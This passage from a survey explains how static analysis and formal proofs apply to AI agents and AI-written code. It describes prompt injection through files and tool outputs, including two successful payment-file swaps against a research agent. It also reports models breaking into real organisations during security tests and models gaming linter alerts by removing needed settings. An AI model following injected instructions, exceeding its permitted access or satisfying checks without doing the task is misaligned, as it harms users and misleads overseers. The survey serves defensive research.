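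The analyser cannot prove that a permitted mail is harmless. The model may send 20 insults to the user's employer, or a false invoice to a customer. A public file may even contain instructions to do so. An attack is called prompt injection when the model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

### If any reply is possible, so is nearly every tool call

Treating the model as an unknown input is sound, but it ignores everything developers know about how the model usually behaves. The analyser has to assume that the model could call any available tool with any argument, so what it can prove depends on how tightly the program restricts the tools.

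| Tool | What the model can do with it | What one can still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Run any shell command | anything the agent's user account can do | almost nothing |
| Send mail to any address | send any text to anyone | at most 20 mails |
| Send mail to listed addresses | send any text to those people | nobody else gets mail |
| Send one of five fixed texts to listed addresses | choose a text and a person | every mail is one of the five texts |

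A shell command would undermine even the limit of 20 calls, because one command can start another program that keeps running after the loop ends. In the last row, a person can read the five texts and decide whether they are harmless, but an agent that can send only those texts is of little use as an assistant.

The `private` flag also blocks some useful actions. After reading the user's private calendar, the agent can't email a colleague to suggest a meeting time.

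### Loops that only the model can end

Many agents have no step counter. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a loop in the bisheng project that keeps calling a model as long as its replies contain web search requests. After each request, the program adds two messages to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no search request, but since the model can return any reply, every reply might contain one, so no termination proof is possible.

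The total number of tokens the model processes in such a loop can grow quickly. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to a history that the program resends in full, the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens in 100 rounds, or about 5 million.

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find these loops. It translates Python code for eight agent frameworks into a common form, then builds a graph of how model calls, tools and agents can trigger one another. It needs this step because the repetition often comes from the framework rather than a visible `while`. It then looks for cycles that repeat costly operations and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a limit on an inner agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop from starting that agent repeatedly.

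IAL-Scan found 340 suspicious cycles in 6,549 public repositories. A language model then classified most of them as false alarms, which left 74 reports. Hou and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In the other six, a limit existed but was hard to detect from the code.

IAL-Scan finds bugs but is not a sound analyser. Hou and colleagues examined 239 places that only a coding agent or a plain language model had flagged, and found seven endless loops that IAL-Scan had missed. Nobody knows how many loops all three methods missed.

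The language model's judgments are also unreliable. Without the model, the tool would have reported all 68 confirmed loops along with 272 false alarms. On two repeat runs, the graph analysis found the same 340 cycles, but the model dismissed four of the confirmed loops in one run and eight in the other. Using models to pick out false alarms, as the Dagstuhl group suggested, would carry the same risk.

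Developers can avoid the problem and make the proof trivial by putting a counter in every loop that calls a model, as in the mail agent.

### What an agent's code can reach

Other analyzers look for dangerous operations that a model could trigger. Sensitive operations are common in agent code, so finding one is weak evidence of a vulnerability. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three agent tools that all run a shell command. The first runs whatever the model passes to it, the second overwrites the model's input with a constant, and the third checks the input against a list of permitted commands.

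Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, builds a small graph around each sensitive operation to show these differences. The graph records which inputs may influence the operation and which checks may protect it. Across 67 repositories, the analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in about 51 minutes. It found a possible path from an input to 41% of them, and a possible check for 13%.

Cui states that the graphs are evidence, not proofs. For Python, the analyser follows values through nearby assignments but not through the whole program, and for JavaScript it does less. A missing path therefore doesn't show that the model has no influence. A check that appears in the graph may still be inadequate.

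Cui reproduced 22 of the behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still going through disclosure, and the other 20 did not count as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use. These 22 are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 23,866 operations are dangerous.

Some leaks appear only when several tools work together. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one tool fetches news and stores its access key in a dictionary that all the tools share. Another tool saves the user's preferences by sending the whole dictionary to a different server. Each tool looks harmless on its own, but together they send the key to a server that should never have it.

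ACaM finds such chains by labelling each data channel as public, internal or secret, and following the labels from tool to tool. A language model answers questions that the labels cannot settle, such as whether a test of `user.role` controls access to something. Its answers cannot override what the static analysis has established. However, it classifies sending the key to the news service, for example, as not a leak, because the service needs the key to identify the user. If such an answer is wrong, ACaM can miss a real leak, so the analysis as a whole is not sound.

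Santra and colleagues annotated 24 agents by hand, including 14 in which they had planted leaks. On a scale where 1 means no missed capabilities and no false ones, ACaM scored 0.983. Its static analysis alone scored 0.934, and the best results from language models alone averaged 0.814. They then ran ACaM on 43 real agents and got 1,920 distinct dangerous paths. They confirmed by hand that the 123 most severe paths exist in the code, left the rest to an AI reviewer, and built working attacks for ten paths. Two of those attacks run as soon as the agent loads a tampered file, before the model does anything.

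Because ACaM treats the model as unknown, it also produces many warnings about prompt injection. Once any tool brings outside text into the model's context, ACaM assumes that every tool the model can call may act on that text. Of the 1,920 paths, 1,692 are openings for prompt injection through a tool. Santra and colleagues say that this exposure is built into how agents work. The warnings are reasonable, but a developer can remove most of the danger only by restricting what the agent may do after reading outside text.

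ACaM excludes three kinds of code: code that changes itself after deployment, compiled or remote components whose source is unavailable, and code written to evade analysis. The first exclusion rules out agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrite their own scaffolding. The third means ACaM assumes attackers hide bad behaviour behind a misleading description but leave the code readable. Like a sound tool, ACaM marks constructs it can't resolve as "unknown" instead of safe. But when a program builds a file name while running, ACaM labels the file "internal" by default, so it can miss a program reading a secret file.

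### A soundness theorem for agent skills

Users can extend many agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that early in 2026 a security company found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 in one marketplace.

A proof that holds for every possible model reply still holds if a skill contains malicious instructions. The skill's code can invalidate the proof, though, because it adds actions the agent can take.

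Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, uses abstract interpretation to check that a skill does no more than it declares. Its abstract domain gives each of eight resources, such as files, the network and the shell, one of four levels:

none ⊑ read ⊑ write ⊑ admin.

A web address in the skill raises the network level to at least "read", and a command that uploads data raises it to "write". If a skill declares only "read" for the network but contains an upload command, SkillFortify reports a violation. The paper's main theorem is that if the tool reports no violation, the skill never exceeds its declared levels when run.

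The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the tool recognises operations by patterns in the text. If a skill reaches the network in a way that matches no pattern, the inferred level stays at "none". A sound analyser would have to assume the worst about any code it doesn't recognise. Bhardwaj concedes that the catalogue of patterns is necessarily partial and that the guarantee covers only the behaviour it models. The absence of run-time errors, which Astrée checks, is undecidable too, although Bhardwaj contrasts the two tools by calling Astrée's property decidable from the program text. They differ because Astrée has a transfer function for every construct in the programs it accepts.

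On 540 test skills, half of them malicious, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%, which implies that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. A miss does not always contradict the theorem, since a malicious skill can stay within the levels it declares. The abstract reports that the tool's information-flow check caught nothing beyond what pattern matching had already caught, although the introduction claims the opposite. A sandbox to enforce the declared levels while a skill runs has been designed but not built.

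### Labels that the program checks as it runs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) contains the strongest theorem in this group. It defines a small programming language for agents, in which every value carries a label that shows whether it is secret, untrusted, both or neither. The conversation with the model has a label too. If an untrusted document enters the conversation, all later model output is untrusted, and so is the result of any code the model writes. A mail tool can reject secret text, and a payment tool can reject an untrusted account number.

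These labels are a more precise version of the `private` flag. A program can use a temporary copy of the conversation to read a document and then discard the copy. The answer stays untrusted, but the main conversation does not become untrusted.

The language enforces its rules during the run, so nobody has to analyse an agent in advance. The theorem is about the language and covers every agent written in it. It is a form of noninterference for programs that make random choices. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each public result for two different secrets. Either total may be less than 1, because the program may never finish. The theorem guarantees some ω with a total of at most 1 such that

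μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every public result.

Suppose that with one secret, a program answers "yes" or "no" with probability ½ each, and with another, it answers "yes" with probability ½ and otherwise never finishes. The theorem allows this program because ω can be ½ for each answer. If the second secret always produced "yes", ω would have to be at least 1 for "yes" and at least ½ for "no", a total of at least 1.5, so the theorem would rule the program out.

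The proof finds ω by over-approximation. Garby and colleagues define a second way to run a program, which replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as its label shows that it depends on a secret. This version behaves identically for both secrets and produces each public result at least as often as the real program does. The proof, which they checked in Lean, makes no assumption about what the model writes or how the program interprets it.

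The language also guards against leaks through branches that a program does not take. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false, then, only if a secret is true, tells it that x is true, and then asks for x. The language stops the run when the program tries to add the second message, because that would let a secret influence a public conversation. Stopping can still reveal one bit, which the theorem permits. An earlier defence for agents, CaMeL, misses a similar leak through ordinary variables. It also restarts blocked programs from outside its monitor, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

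### Two successful attacks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in their language and tested it on simulated banking tasks. Randori first tries out its code on an imitation of the bank until the code works, and only then runs it on the simulated account. Its plans can also contain "endorsements", which relabel chosen untrusted data as trusted. Without them, the agent could never pay a bill it had read in a file. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data cannot reveal secrets, but endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted instructions.

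The benchmark pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. The table gives results for two of the three models tested. Some CaMeL runs did not finish, so the totals for CaMeL are smaller.

| Agent | MiMo-v2.5: tasks completed without attacks | MiMo-v2.5: attacks resisted | GPT-5.2: tasks completed without attacks | GPT-5.2: attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 65% | 432 of 432 | 75% | 430 of 432 |
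| Randori without endorsements | 54% | 432 of 432 | not reported | not reported |
| CaMeL, rules off | 71% | 378 of 382 | 67% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 357 of 357 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |

With 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The labels also explain less of the security results than they seem to. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that an ordinary plan for the task would not use. The agent writes its plan before it reads any untrusted data, so those attacks usually fail even without labels. Two of the 97 succeeded against CaMeL with its rules off, both when the task was to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL had written a plan that could run whichever tool the instructions called for, so the attacker could choose the tool.

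The two successful attacks on Randori worked the same way. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file with a different payment request. Without endorsements, the attack fails, but the agent also can't complete the task when the file is genuine. Labels don't distinguish the two cases, because they record where the payment details came from, and both times that is the file the user named. To tell the cases apart, the program would have to evaluate what the text means, as with the permitted mail.

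The theorem also depends on the tools' developers labeling each source of data correctly and putting checks on every dangerous tool. Garby and colleagues simulated the bank inside their language and list connections to real outside systems as future work.

### Where the program runs

A proof about an agent's code depends on assumptions about the initial state and about what each tool can reach. Suppose an operator adds a feature to the mail agent that saves `history` and reloads it after a restart. The program then starts with `private` set to false and private text already in `history`, so it could mail that text to anyone. The code inside the loop has not changed, but the invariant is already false when the loop begins. Each restart also allows another 20 tool calls.

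The analysers described above read source code, which rarely shows such settings. AgentSecGraph found no explicit information about permissions for any of its 23,866 operations, and it leaves permissions that depend on deployment as unknown. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests with misconfigured environments. A correct proof about an agent's code would not have ruled out these break-ins if the proof assumed that the tools could reach only test machines.

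Operators can enforce some of these assumptions outside the agent. For example, they can run the mail agent under an account that cannot open private files, or block every network connection except the one to the mail server. Someone still has to check that those settings are in force on the machine where the agent runs.

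## Algorithms written by AI and the proposal that they carry proofs

AI systems also write ordinary programs that, unlike agents, run without calling a model. An analyser proves properties of such a program from its text, so it needs no assumptions about the system that wrote it. Sorting three numbers is a small enough task to show what the analyser can prove and what people still have to specify.

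*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presented AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that writes short routines in assembly language, the readable form of machine code. AlphaDev treats programming as a game. Each move adds an instruction, and the score depends on whether the program handles a set of test inputs correctly and on how short or fast it is. A widely used C++ library now includes AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly.

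### One instruction fewer

The standard routine for three numbers has three compare-and-swap steps:

```
if b > c: b, c = c, b
if a > c: a, c = c, a
if a > b: a, b = b, a
```

The first step puts b and c in order, the second moves the largest number into c, and the third puts a and b in order. In the assembly version that Justine (2023) shows, each step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves, which copy a number only if the comparison had a certain result. Loading and storing the three numbers takes another six, for a total of 18.

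AlphaDev found a version with 17. When the last two steps begin, b ≤ c already holds. Together these steps compute

- new a = min(a, b, c)
- new b = max(min(a, c), b)
- new c = max(a, c).

Since b ≤ c, min(a, b, c) is the same as min(a, b), and computing the simpler expression saves one copy.

The shortcut is wrong without the first step. If a, b and c are 2, 3 and 1, the shortened last two steps give 2, 3 and 2, which is out of order and has lost the 1. To justify the shortcut, an analyser has to represent the relation b ≤ c, which intervals cannot do.

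Mankowitz and colleagues also reported that an exhaustive search through about 10³² programs proved that 17 instructions is the minimum. Neri (2023) disputed this with two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, and presented a simple C++ routine that ran faster than AlphaDev's. After subtracting the overhead of the test, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer than the C++ one with one compiler and 24% longer with another. Newer compilers turn the C++ routine into 18 instructions, so the shortest program is not always the fastest. An exhaustive search covers only the programs its rules allow, so its result depends on assumptions, as the result of a static analysis does.

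### Ordered output can still be wrong

An analyser can add a hidden counter that goes up by 1 at each comparison in the standard routine. The routine has no loop, so an interval analysis finds that the counter ends at exactly 3. Counting swaps the same way gives the interval [0, 3], meaning the routine makes at most 3 swaps. If the numbers are in an array, the routine uses only positions 0, 1 and 2, so the analysis also proves that it stays inside the array.

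Intervals cannot prove that the output is in order. If all three inputs lie in [0, 100], the analysis gives [0, 100] for each output, which allows a to be 50 and b to be 3. The domain of zones, which bounds differences between variables, does better:

| After step | What the domain records |
|---|---|
| 1 | b − c ≤ 0 |
| 2 | a − c ≤ 0 and b − c ≤ 0 |
| 3 | a − b ≤ 0 and b − c ≤ 0 |

In step 2, if a is already at most c, nothing moves and both facts hold. If a is larger, the swap puts it in c. The old c was at least b, so the new c is larger than both other numbers. Step 3 then orders a and b without changing c, so the output is sorted for every input.

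This program passes all the same checks:

```
a = 0
b = 0
c = 0
```

A program can produce ordered output, make no comparisons, and use no more memory than the sorting routine, yet be useless for sorting because it doesn't return the numbers it received. The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

Neither intervals nor zones can prove this for the sorting routine, even if the analyser keeps copies of the inputs. After the first step, b holds either its old value or c's. The join of the two cases keeps only the constraints that hold in both, so it loses both equalities. A domain of linear equations could prove that the sum stays the same, but that would not rule out a routine that turns 1, 2, 3 into 0, 0, 6, which is also in order and has the same sum.

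An analyser can succeed by keeping the cases separate. For AlphaDev's shortened steps, let a, b and c be the values after the first step, so b ≤ c.

| Case | New a | New b | New c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a | b | c |
| b < a ≤ c | b | a | c |
| c < a | b | c | a |

Each row contains a, b and c exactly once and lists them in increasing order, so the shortened routine sorts correctly.

### When tests amount to a proof

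Mankowitz and colleagues checked three-element routines by running them on all arrangements of three elements. Such a test can be a complete proof for a program that only compares and copies its inputs, because the program's behaviour depends only on their relative order. It treats 1, 2, 3 exactly as it treats 10, 500, 900. Counting ties, three numbers have 13 possible orders, five have 541 and eight have 545,835, which is few enough for a computer to try them all.

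AlphaDev also wrote a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores whole numbers in as few bytes as possible. The decoder has 27 instructions, compared with 31 for the human version, and is about three times as fast on single values. Mankowitz and colleagues checked it on 80 inputs that cover common uses. A decoder does arithmetic on its input, so success on one number doesn't guarantee success on others, and a 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values. Here a sound analysis would add results that hold for every input, which the tests cannot provide.

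The sorting routines in the C++ library also differ from the programs that AlphaDev tested. Engineers translated the assembly code into C++, which each user's compiler turns back into machine code. A proof about AlphaDev's instructions would not cover either translation.

### Bug finders on AI-written code

Most code that language models write has no specification as short as the one for sorting. Developers often check it with tools that look for suspicious patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these tools, Semgrep and Bandit, on Python programs written by three language models. Both tools apply a list of rules to the program text. Neither is a sound analyser, so the absence of an alert does not prove that a program is secure.

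On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, between 62% and 87% of working programs failed at least one security test, and the tools flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. Results were quite different on the other two benchmarks, BaxBench, which attacks running web applications, and RiskyPy, whose tasks were chosen because the tools raised alerts on sample solutions. The table covers working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, over three runs.

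| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Insecure programs that the tools flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

An alert gave little information about whether a program was insecure. On BaxBench, flagged programs were insecure slightly less often than working programs in general. On RiskyPy, the tools caught nearly every insecure program, but only because they flagged about 90% of all working programs. The RiskyPy figures are less certain than the others because a language model judged which programs were secure. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, and the model agreed with each of them about three-quarters of the time.

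Lunghi and colleagues also used the alerts to guide the models. In one method, software runs Semgrep after each line the model writes, deletes any flagged line and everything after it, and tells the model about the alert before letting it continue. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and triggered no alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%. But the share of programs that worked and were judged secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%, so counting alerts greatly exaggerated the improvement.

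On BaxBench, the guidance did harm. The tasks require a web server to accept connections from other machines, and a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the alert. Other machines could then not reach the servers, so both the attacks and the functional tests failed.

A sound analyser would prevent part of this, because a model could not hide a violation of the checked property by rewriting the code until the alert disappeared. The model could still satisfy the analyser with a program that does nothing useful, like the one that writes three zeros. The analyser would also need a specification to find many of the flaws that rules miss. For example, code that lets any user delete any account may have no run-time error, so the analyser would need a statement of who may delete what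 to detect the flaw.

An analyser's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote the program, but its precision often does. Developers could ask a language model for code as restricted as Airbus's, without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and have the analyser reject anything else.

### Transfer functions proposed by a language model

According to Ferrara and colleagues, Patrick Cousot listed automating the design of transfer functions as an unsolved problem at the Dagstuhl seminar. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) used language models to design these functions for analysers that check neural networks.

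One of their examples is HardSigmoid, which some networks use in place of ReLU. For an input z, its value is 0 when z is below −3, z/6 + 1/2 when z is between −3 and 3, and 1 when z is above 3. The DeepPoly method needs a straight line above the function for any range of inputs.

Suppose the range is [−1, 5] and a model generates a rule that joins the function's two end points, which works for ReLU. The line runs from 1/3 at −1 to 1 at 5. At z = 3 the line is at 7/9 but the function is at 1, so the rule is unsound. The model might then generate the line z/6 + 1/2, which is never below the function on this range. But on [−4, 5] it fails at z = −4, where the line is at −1/6 and the function is at 0. A transfer function has to work for every range, so the rule needs a separate case for ranges that start below −3.

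In Gu and colleagues' system, a language model writes several candidate rules in a small special-purpose language. Conventional software checks that the rules are well formed, and a second model repairs the faulty ones where it can. A tool based on the solver Z3 then either proves a rule sound for every description in the domain or produces a counterexample. If no candidate is sound, the system scores how far each one is from soundness and puts the best candidate and its counterexample into the next prompt. It stops after a set number of attempts.

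Gu and colleagues report that the resulting rules were as good as handwritten ones for common functions, and that the system also found precise rules for functions that had none in the literature, including HardSigmoid. The system accepts a rule only after a proof, so the trusted base includes Z3 and the definition of the special-purpose language but not the language models.

The proof shows that a rule is sound, but not that it is precise. The rule "HardSigmoid is at most 1" is sound for every input range but often too loose to be useful. The user also has to choose the abstract domain, so such a system would not have found the ellipses that Astrée needed for digital filters. Gu and colleagues chose neural networks partly because the networks' bounded inputs make the problem easier than for general programs.

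### When the model's judgement is the evidence

Some questions have no checker like Z3. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a program that handles payment requests with two outside libraries, one to read the request and the other to verify its signature. The analyser has no access to the source code of either library, so any conclusion has to come from documents such as manuals and security warnings, which a language model can read.

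Mitchell and Wang propose breaking the review into small claims, such as "this parser is safe for this use". For each claim, the model grades the evidence in favour and the evidence against as absent, weak or strong. New evidence can raise a grade but never lower it. When an assessment changes, the system queries the model again about related claims.

In the example, a general search first finds weak support for the claim about the parser. The model then detects that the payment code doesn't check the data it receives and that the signature may not cover all of that data. The system sends the model back to the parser with a narrower question, which turns up strong evidence of a flaw, so the claim now has strong evidence against it as well as the earlier weak support.

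This procedure has to stop, because each of the example's seven claims can rise by at most four grades, which allows no more than 28 changes. An abstract interpreter with a finite domain stops for the same reason. But the grades don't describe sets of program states, so there is no soundness condition for them to meet. If the model misreads a manual and records strong support for a false claim, the procedure isn't guaranteed to detect the mistake, and it can't lower the grade later.

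Mitchell and Wang describe their work as in progress, without an implementation or experiments, and say that the grades are not an abstract domain in the classical sense. The method could still improve on a single unstructured answer from a model, because it records what each conclusion depends on. The Dagstuhl group suggested running several models on the same code and checking whether they agree. Agreement can also increase confidence, but the models may share the same mistake.

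### Finding an invariant and checking one

Gu and colleagues' system uses AI to find a rule and conventional software to check it. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) proved in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* that finding is harder than checking in a precise sense. They define an analyser as an algorithm that takes a program and returns a statement about it, and a verifier as one that takes a program and a statement and answers "true" or "don't know".

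Any analyser can serve as a verifier. We can check whether x is at most 100 by running the analyser and seeing whether its answer, perhaps "x is at most 60", implies the statement. If there are only finitely many possible statements, a verifier that meets some reasonable conditions can serve as an analyser, by trying them all and keeping the strongest one it can prove. One such condition is that if the verifier can prove two statements separately, it can also prove their conjunction.

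When there are infinitely many possible statements, no general method can turn every reasonable verifier into an equally powerful analyser. The proof uses statements of the form "this program stops within n steps on input 0", along with one trivial statement that is true of every program. A verifier only has to run the program for n steps and check whether it has stopped. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the exact number of steps if the program stops, and the trivial statement if it never does. It would therefore decide whether any given program stops on input 0, which is impossible.

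Language models are algorithms too, so this limit applies to them. For some programs, a model will fail to find an invariant that a checker would have accepted. The theorem doesn't show that this happens often, or that finding the invariant of any particular program is hard. It also doesn't cover how long a search would take. A verifier could in theory try every interval of 32-bit integers, but there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ of them.

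Cousot and colleagues prove a version of Rice's theorem for both kinds of tool. For any useful set of statements about what programs compute, every sound verifier returns "don't know" for some true statements. In practice, the finder can often help by supplying intermediate steps. For the sorting routine, these steps would be the table of three cases and the facts that hold after each compare-and-swap. A checker can confirm each line separately, without searching.

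### The case for programs that carry proofs

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed that a program should come with a proof that it is safe to run. They applied this idea, called proof-carrying code, to filtering packets in an operating-system kernel. Engineers later developed eBPF for the same job. The kernel checks the proof before it runs the program, so both the program and the proof can come from an untrusted source.

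Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extended this idea to advanced AI in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). Their argument depends on five premises:

1. Tests leave gaps that a very capable AI could exploit, but no intelligence can do what a correct proof shows to be impossible.
2. People can express the important safety requirements mathematically.
3. AI will be able to write the programs and the proofs, if necessary by extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code.
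4. A small trusted program can check the proofs, however they were found.
5. Hardware can refuse to run code that has no valid proof.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader framework with three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may instead prove a limit on the probability of harm. The braking guard described earlier has the same structure, with the car's physics as the world model and "never hit the wall" as the specification.

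The premise about checking proofs has the best support. People have built proof checkers and analysers with machine-checked proofs of their own, such as Keel and Verasco, although the bugs in BCF's checker show that small size does not guarantee correctness. AI systems have become better at writing proofs, so this part of the plan looks more realistic than it did in 2023.

Rewriting a neural network as ordinary code has worked only on a small scale. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues automatically turned small trained networks into Python programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Nobody has done this for a large language model. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework depends less on such a translation, because the verifier can check a network's proposed actions instead of the network itself.

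### Objections about the world, the specification and the hardware

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the model of it is accurate. The most serious threats from AI involve systems too complicated to model well, such as human bodies and societies. A car's guard needs only a few numbers, but a guard for a system that advises millions of people would have to predict what those people do.

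Supporters reply that a world model doesn't need to be exact. It can allow for every braking force from the worst road to the best, or give only probabilities. Allowing for a whole range is over-approximation, which can cause false alarms. A model that allows for anything a reader might do after receiving a message also allows for harm, so a verifier that uses it would reject every message, even harmless ones. The reply works when the system can act safely even under the worst realistic behaviour of its surroundings, as the car can.

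Specifications raise a separate problem, because nobody has a formula for a harmful answer. The usual reply is to begin with narrower requirements. A machine that makes DNA could carry a proof that it never produces a sequence on a fixed list. That would be useful, but would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence missing from the list. AI could also help write specifications, but people would still have to judge whether they express the right requirement. For example, a model asked for a program with a proof that its output is in order could write one that outputs the three zeros, and the proof would be valid.

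Even when people understand a program completely, a proof about it does not cover hardware behaviour that its model leaves out. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that rapidly rereading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The following year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used this effect to escape from Google's Native Client by changing instructions that its checker had already approved, without writing to them. Google then made the checker reject an instruction that the attack relied on, but only after the attack was known.

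Dickson also doubts that a physical machine can carry its proof with it. A computer can check bit by bit that a program is the one the proof describes, but someone who receives a robot would have to inspect its motors and sensors, and inspect them again after wear or tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases the cryptographic keys it needs to operate. This would make attacks harder, but the guarantee would then depend on the tamper detector.

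These objections weaken the claim that proofs are the only path to control, though they don't refute the claim that proofs give stronger guarantees than tests about whatever they cover. A proof about an AI system in the world depends on a model that people can support only with observations and tests, so it cannot replace those methods.

### The British programme in 2026

The main public effort based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. The plan included choosing a single new organisation to do the machine-learning work, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for it.

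ARIA cancelled the selection in 2025. In an interview published that November, ARIA (2025) said the programme's mathematical tools would no longer be mainly for controlling physical systems and would also cover software and hardware verification. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple has since moved from leading the programme to advising it.

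In January 2026, he said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option was to control and mitigate the harm (Mint, *‘We will be outcompeted’*). He was one of the framework's main authors and no longer expected a general solution soon, but this doesn't show that the framework is wrong.

The programme's new plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other products. As evidence of what such agents can do, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test does not show that a model can prove a large program correct.

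ARIA now wants to apply the toolkit to cybersecurity first. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, it invited proposals for projects to test whether AI-enabled formal methods can make highly reliable cyber defence practical at scale. Dickson's objection about world models is weaker here, because a program's text is available in full and its behaviour depends mostly on rules that people designed. Engineers still have to write those rules down completely, decide what the software must never do, and account for hardware effects like the flipped bits.
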